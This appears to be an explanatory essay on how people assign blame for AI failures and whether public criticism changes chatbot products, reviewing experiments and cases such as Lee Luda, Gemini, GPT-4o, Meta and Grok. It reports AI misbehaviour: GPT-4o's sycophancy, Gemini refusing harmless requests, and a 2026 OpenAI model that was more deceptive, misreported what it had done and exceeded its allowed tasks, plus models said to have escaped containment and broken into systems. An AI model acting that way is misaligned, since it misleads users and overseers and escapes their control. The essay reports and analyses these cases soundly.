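Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Measuring this requires a benchmark for where the share should have gone, and they used two. Under the absolute benchmark, the company takes on the AI's entire share, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Under the proportional benchmark, the AI is excluded and the other three parties' shares are scaled up proportionally to total 100%.

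Three jurors gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, and their second answers show how the benchmarks work:

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute benchmark | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second answer, juror P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
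| Second answer, juror P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant P167 gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, so none went to the user or the victim. Participant P099 divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to the blame each already had. The user gained 6 points and the victim 2. Those 8 points count as leakage under the absolute benchmark, but not under the proportional one.

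P033's second answer leaks by both benchmarks. The victim gained 15 points and the user 10, but the AI's share had been only 15. The other 10 points came from the company, whose share fell from 40% to 30%. The proportional benchmark divides each of the first shares by 85, the total without the AI, so the company should have received 40/85, or 47.1%. It received 17.1 points less, of which about 13.2 went to the victim and 3.8 to the user. A victim claiming $100,000 would have lost $10,000 to their own share of the fault under the first answer and $25,000 under the second.

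By the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional benchmark, it leaked in only 26 of 95, or 27%. (Two jurors had given the AI all of the fault, which left nothing to scale up.)

The results differ so much because many jurors did roughly what P099 did. A juror who spreads the AI's share evenly over the remaining parties gives some of it to the victim or the user, if they already had any fault. The absolute benchmark counts this as a leak, while the proportional one counts only what the victim and the user gain beyond it. The proportional benchmark can also miss cases where the company escapes blame entirely. If a juror blames the AI and gives the company nothing, scaling up the other parties' shares still leaves the company with nothing, so the benchmark shows no leak.

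Which figure is more relevant depends on how much responsibility one thinks a company bears for its AI. If a company must answer for whatever its chatbot does, as Air Canada had to, the absolute benchmark is the relevant one, and by that measure jurors usually blamed the company less than it deserved. If the AI's share of the blame was never the company's, the proportional benchmark is the relevant one, and it shows a real shift of blame towards the victim or user in about a quarter of cases. The higher figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of these jurors shifted blame to the victim or user.

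The experiment also roughly tests the shorthand reading, which holds that people who blame an AI really mean its company. If so, they should move the AI's share of the blame to the company once they learn that the AI can't keep it. Some jurors did, including one who wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden," but most didn't. The test is biased against the shorthand reading, though, because the form listed the company and the AI side by side. A juror who saw no difference between them had probably put all of the blame under the company from the start, and so wasn't among the 97 records.

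Some of the apparent leakage may just be people changing their minds. Every juror learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, so no comparison group answered the same question twice without being told this. Removing the AI's share of blame can't by itself explain P033's answer, since P033 also took blame away from the company. The percentages are also fairly imprecise because the 97 records come from only 74 people.

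Mind perception played little part here, which seems to contradict Joo. Jurors who credited AI with more agency or feeling assigned it only slightly more fault, and the correlations (0.12 and 0.11) were small enough to be due to chance. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that jurors used in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story. People can evidently assign fault to a machine without thinking it feels anything, since two-thirds of the jurors gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feeling. Those uniform scores also left little variation that could correlate with fault.

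### Whether people aim blame at whoever can pay

In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues told jurors what their percentages would mean in money. Some learned about joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full compensation from any defendant at fault. Under this rule, a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay the share of a user who has no money. Others learned about rules that deny a victim compensation if the victim's own fault reaches a certain level. An on-screen calculator showed the effect of each answer.

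Few jurors used this knowledge to help the victim. Their answers crossed one of the legal thresholds in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned about these rules. Across all the rules, the information made an outcome favourable to the victim an estimated 4 percentage points more likely. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

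These jurors mostly assigned blame according to what they believed each party had done, rather than to impose costs, even when they could see on the screen who would pay. If people online behave similarly, they will blame the company when they believe it did something wrong, not merely because it is the only party that can repair the chatbot. Evidence about the company's conduct would then matter more than reminders of its power.

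Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to everyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly, so that a victim could still collect damages from the company for the share of blame that had shifted to the user. This would not help victims who were blamed themselves, as in the 23 records where blame shifted to the victim alone. No such rule exists outside the courts, so nothing transfers blame back to the company when the public decides that a chatbot's user was the real culprit.

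### From one AI to all of them

Blame can also spread from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, in general were to do various immoral things.

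One chatbot's misconduct raised this rating for all chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 on a 7-point scale. The rating for human assistants rose similarly, from 2.67 to 3.49. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The rating of AIs again rose, from 2.51 to 3.61, but the rating of humans hardly changed.

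Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AI systems as much alike but know from experience how varied humans are. Even after reading about a malicious AI, however, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general, whose rating was above 4 throughout. The double standard therefore lies in how easily one case changed people's opinion of AIs, rather than in their overall opinion of them.

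This kind of spillover could ease the pressure on a company whose chatbot has misbehaved. Public anger hurts a company most when its customers can switch to a rival they consider better. If people conclude from Grok's posts that all chatbots are bigoted, they have less reason to leave Grok for Claude or ChatGPT. Some may stop using chatbots altogether, but then xAI's competitors also lose users over a fault they can't fix.

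Those competitors may respond by advertising how they differ or by supporting common safety rules. Either could improve chatbots in general, but more slowly and less directly than if xAI lost customers. This assumes that spillover occurs between rival brands, which Manoli and colleagues didn't test. Neither AI assistant in their study had a maker, and participants gave their opinions right after reading the story. People who use several chatbots may distinguish between them as easily as they do between newspapers.

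### Named brands and real anger

Almost all of these experiments use invented companies, such as Videy and Systemy, so participants have no prior opinion of them. In contrast, many people already admire or detest Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. Someone who detests Musk may blame him for anything Grok writes, while an admirer may blame the user who provoked it. Either reaction could easily affect blame more than describing an AI as having a hobby does. Shank and DeSanti came closer to this situation by using real incidents, but none of the studies compares a famous brand with an unknown one.

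Most of the AI systems in the vignettes also aren't chatbots. They choose job applicants, rank patients, label photographs or spread fertilizer. Few of them talk, and none can answer a complaint with a fluent apology, so a real chatbot may seem to have more of a mind than any of them. Joo collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when most of her participants had probably never had a long conversation with a machine. Their ideas about AI may be out of date, though jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' much more recent study still mostly assigned the AI no fault.

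Participants who read a vignette also know what happened. In Joo's third study, they knew who had funded the AI, who had programmed it and who made the final decisions. In a real outcry, people usually start with only a screenshot and get the company's account later. Experiments could present information in this order and measure whether the company's account shifts blame to users or to the chatbot.

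Participants read alone and with little at stake, whereas people in an outcry see one another's posts and may blame whoever the first posts blame. Joo points out that her studies measure blame as a judgment and leave out anger. In her second study, people found the AI with a personality more at fault but didn't like or trust it any less. An outcry probably depends more on anger than on careful judgments of fault, and people may not be angry at the same target they judge to be at fault.

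The most important limitation for a company is that participants in these studies only gave ratings. None had to decide whether to cancel a subscription, complain to a regulator or pull an advertisement. A more useful experiment would show people the same offensive post under headlines that name Grok, xAI's Grok or xAI alone, and then offer them a real choice, such as a small payment to use either Grok or a competitor. Critics would have good reason to care which name they use if the headline changed people's choices, but the company could probably ignore an effect that appeared only in the ratings.

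## Whether public criticism changes products: other chatbots and a named audit

Tay, Sydney and Grok became famous for going badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to what criticism usually achieves. Cases from a South Korean start-up, Google, OpenAI and Meta cover a wider range of complaints, but they also made the news, so they can't show how often companies ignore complaints. The closest thing to a controlled test of public criticism involved facial analysis software rather than chatbots.

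### Lee Luda and a fine for a different fault

In January 2021 people in South Korea complained that Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. The chatbot had attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Its developer, the start-up Scatter Lab, withdrew it and announced it would discard Luda's database and trained model, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported. Discarding a model is more drastic than editing a prompt, because the company then has to train a new one.

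News reports about Luda prompted South Korea's privacy regulator to investigate. It found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on 9.4 billion mobile chats from about 600,000 users of its other services without their consent (Lee, 2021, *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*). In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law, or about 15 US cents for each person whose chats the company had used. Some users also sued. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, more than four years after the scandal, and the case is under appeal (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*).

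The public had complained about Luda's insults, but the penalties and the lawsuit concerned Scatter Lab's use of private data. The company could have satisfied the regulator by getting proper consent for the same kind of conversations, and a new model could then have learned the same prejudices from them. Showing that the relaunched Luda had fixed the original fault would therefore require comparing the old and new versions' replies to similar users.

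### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini went viral for historically inaccurate images that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, because its users live all over the world. But it hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. So Google's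 own safeguards caused part of the problem, as Microsoft's did when Zo avoided whole topics.

The pause was a surface fix and another overcorrection, since it also stopped accurate pictures of people. Raghavan promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the feature returned, which would be a process fix. Google eventually brought the feature back, but his post set no standard for the tests, so readers couldn't judge from it whether the new version had passed. He also declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce offensive results, and committed Google only to act whenever it identified a problem. That was honest about the technology, but it meant the next correction would again depend on someone noticing the fault.

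Critics mostly named Gemini, though some headlines also named Google. Raghavan accepted the mistake as Google's, but he stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine and recommended Search for reliable information. A separate product name can protect a company in this way, because even readers who know that Google makes Gemini may not let its failure affect their opinion of Search, which earns Google much of its money.

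### ChatGPT's flattery and the tests that missed it

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025. The company said some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measurements and user trial had looked good. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release.

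Public criticism therefore gave OpenAI a second chance to act on a doubt it had already overruled. Some of this criticism was unusually precise. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the model contradicted the company's published rules for behaviour, which include a section against sycophancy. Because he named the company and held it to its own rules, OpenAI could hardly reply that critics had misunderstood what ChatGPT was for.

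OpenAI's explanation also improved. The programmer Willison (2025) had criticized its first statement as "relatively thin". When OpenAI published a much longer one on 2 May, he welcomed it and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system fails. One blogger's complaint may not have influenced the longer statement, because OpenAI had its own reasons to investigate.

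Besides its promises on sycophancy tests and launch decisions, OpenAI said in the longer statement that it would announce even subtle updates and consider an early trial for volunteers. These are process changes aimed at the cause it had described. The promise to announce updates is the easiest for outsiders to check, and the promise to block a launch on testers' doubts alone is the hardest because the public would never see a blocked model.

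The rollback removed the worst version, but OpenAI admitted that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. It described the restored version only as "more balanced". If later models flattered users, this could be a new failure or an old one that the rollback never fully removed.

### Meta's written rules on children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document with more than 200 pages of rules for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, adds that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

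People at Meta had written the rules, so nobody could treat the chatbot as the culprit. By Reuters' account, Meta removed the passages about romance with children before the public outcry, after the agency sent it questions earlier that month. The US senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that it hadn't revised the rules until the report made them public. On either account, Meta's own reviewers had approved the rules, and the company changed them only after outsiders had seen them. Markey had also written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about its chatbots in September 2023, yet the company was using these rules in 2025.

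Meta's change to the rules that guide training was a process fix, but a narrow one. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and Meta declined to release the new version. The document also allowed Meta's assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and Meta didn't comment on that passage. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on sexual role-play with minors inconsistently. If staff weren't following the existing rule, a clearer one may have made little difference.

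The Washington Post soon reported that Meta's chatbots had also given teenagers information about suicide and self-harm, and that one had discussed a joint suicide, according to Communicate Online's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny*. This harm was related to the one Reuters had reported but different in kind, so it wasn't strictly a recurrence. Still, it suggests that Meta had started by fixing the problem in the Reuters story, not by looking at everything its chatbots might say to a child.

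Larger changes took months. In October, Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see which topics their children discussed with them (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide because it was building a better version. Fortune (2026) noted that the company announced this quietly, in an update to the October post, days before a trial in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general of Texas were also investigating, and that Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of the trial. Given this legal pressure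 and the five months that had passed since the Reuters story, public anger alone is unlikely to explain the suspension.

In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents in four countries when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person checks each flagged chat before an alert goes out, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The company also asked more than 75 clinicians to review its assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts, and is using their advice partly to keep the assistant from ending such conversations too abruptly. This guards against overcorrection, since a chatbot that stopped responding whenever a teenager mentioned suicide would avoid embarrassing screenshots but might leave the teenager worse off. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that by October parents could also see the topics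 teenagers raised in the app, but not the conversations.

Meta's process fixes went further than the other three companies' did, at least on paper, but Meta made them over a year while under scrutiny from investigators, a court and the press.

### An audit that named some companies and not others

In each of these cases, the company might have made the same repair without public criticism. A better test would compare products that critics had named with similar products they hadn't. Raji and Buolamwini made a similar comparison for software that guesses whether a person in a photograph is male or female.

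In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They tested the products on photographs mostly balanced by sex and skin tone, and found that all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They named the companies, and The New York Times covered the results.

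*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on those companies' updated products and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named. In the table, the gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
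|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies improved most where the audit had found them weakest. Their error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. The companies also had the most room to improve on darker-skinned women. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit led to the changes than the timing alone.

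Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had results in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. This fits the idea that naming made the difference, but the comparison has a serious gap because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. They picked the original three partly for their market share, and later added Amazon because it was promoting its technology to the police. They added Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit, which means it knew about the criticism too.

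The study also does not isolate the effect of publicity. In December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press report, the researchers sent the three companies their results with the company names removed. When they presented the audit publicly the following February, IBM already had results from an updated product. It must have done at least some of that work before the outcry, perhaps because it knew one was coming. Meta likewise changed its rules on children when Reuters sent questions. In both cases, a private warning that publication was coming seems to have been enough to make the company start fixing the problem.

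The second test was necessary because customers who saw only IBM's own figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The improvement on this one task was also weak evidence about face recognition as a whole. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, including many that decide whether two photographs show the same person. These wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program. IBM's repair also caused a new problem, because the company built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects hadn't agreed to this use. In June 2020, mass protests against racism in the United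 States, a much larger source of pressure than one audit, led IBM to leave the face recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft to stop selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily.

This evidence is dated, and the audited products were much simpler than a chatbot. Each photograph in the audit had a single correct label, so the researchers could count mistakes and later repeat the same test. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and people may disagree about which answers are offensive. A company can also make it behave well on the questions in a known test while other questions still produce the fault. The customers for face analysis were mainly other software developers, who could compare several suppliers on one number. Most people who see an offensive post by a chatbot have no such comparison.

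The Anti-Defamation League could turn its 2025 test of six chatbots into a similar study by repeating it to see whether Grok had improved on its score of 21 out of 100. But it named all six models, so there would be no unnamed group to compare them with. An auditor could create such a group by testing a dozen chatbots, publishing the results of six chosen at random and keeping the rest private until a second test. Users would not learn about the faults in the other six until then, which would be hard to justify if any of the faults were dangerous.

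### A letter about ballot deadlines

In August 2024, five US secretaries of state wrote an open letter to Elon Musk after reports that Grok had repeatedly given false information about ballot deadlines. Secretaries of state run elections in many states. The five urged Musk to "immediately implement changes" so that voters would get accurate information. Grok then began putting a link to Vote.gov, an official website, above its answers to election questions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

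This criticism avoided several weaknesses of a viral complaint. The officials wrote to Musk, who could order a change, and objected to a fault that anyone could check against an official calendar. He could not reasonably dismiss a ballot deadline as a matter of political opinion. The letter also came from public officials in an election year, so its clear wording alone can't explain its effect.

Still, the link only lets careful voters check an answer, and the answer below it may be as wrong as before. The secretaries had specified the goal and left the method to xAI, which chose an easy one. They might have achieved more by also asking for a test, such as requiring Grok to give the right deadline for all 50 states on repeated attempts.

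A later experiment suggests that Grok still gave wrong answers confidently. In February 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave the new Grok 3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked it to identify each source. It found the right article 21% of the time, got every detail right in only five cases, and never declined to answer. More than half of the links it gave led to error pages. Identifying articles is a different task from looking up a deadline, so this isn't a recurrence of the fault in the letter. But both reflect a tendency toward confident error, which the link to Vote.gov did not address.

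### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This time the company acted before the public could use the model or complain about it. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some of them it didn't accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

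The decision was a setback for OpenAI, which had meant the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex and was a day away from its annual developer conference. It was consistent with the company's promise in May 2025 to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But in 2025 OpenAI's tests had looked good and only some testers had doubts, whereas the new model did worse than the previous one in two safety evaluations. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that it would hold back a model when test results are good but some testers have doubts.

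OpenAI was also under outside pressure when it scrapped the launch. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that since July, OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had accessed an Australian health database. The week before that decision, the company had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks with external tools. It had much more to lose from another incident than it would have had a year earlier. Criticism of earlier models may therefore have helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, even though nobody outside the company had criticized Astra itself.

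The newspaper calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. Such decisions may seem rare partly because companies have little reason to announce them, and to outsiders an unannounced delay of a month looks like a slightly later launch.

### What a scandal costs the company

If public blame works as pressure, scandals should hurt companies, but there is little evidence that they do. Researchers often measure the effect of bad news on a company with an event study, which compares the change in the company's share price with the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market but falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the other 2 percentage points may be due to the news.

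This method works poorly for chatbot scandals. Scatter Lab, OpenAI and xAI had no publicly traded shares when the episodes described here took place. Google's parent company and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of even a disastrous chatbot failure could be hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes. A fall in the share price wouldn't prove much either, because investors might have sold for different reasons. They might have expected fewer users, or they might have taken the fault as a sign that the company was behind in AI generally, and only the first would be a loss caused by blame.

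User numbers would be more direct evidence, but companies rarely publish them in enough detail. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If half a million of them had left over the flattery, normal growth could have offset that 0.1% loss within days. Users also don't always leave when a product has a fault. The flattering model looked like an improvement in OpenAI's trial before the launch, so a company that watched only usage might have decided to keep the fault.

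A company's spending on safety would show whether it had paid for a lasting fix. OpenAI, Google and Meta all promised new tests or controls after their scandals, but didn't say in their announcements how many people would do the work or what it would cost. The closest figure is Meta's count of clinicians, which doesn't show how long they worked or how many of their suggestions the company adopted. If a company published the size of its safety team every year, outsiders could see whether the team grew after a scandal and whether it shrank again after press coverage declined.
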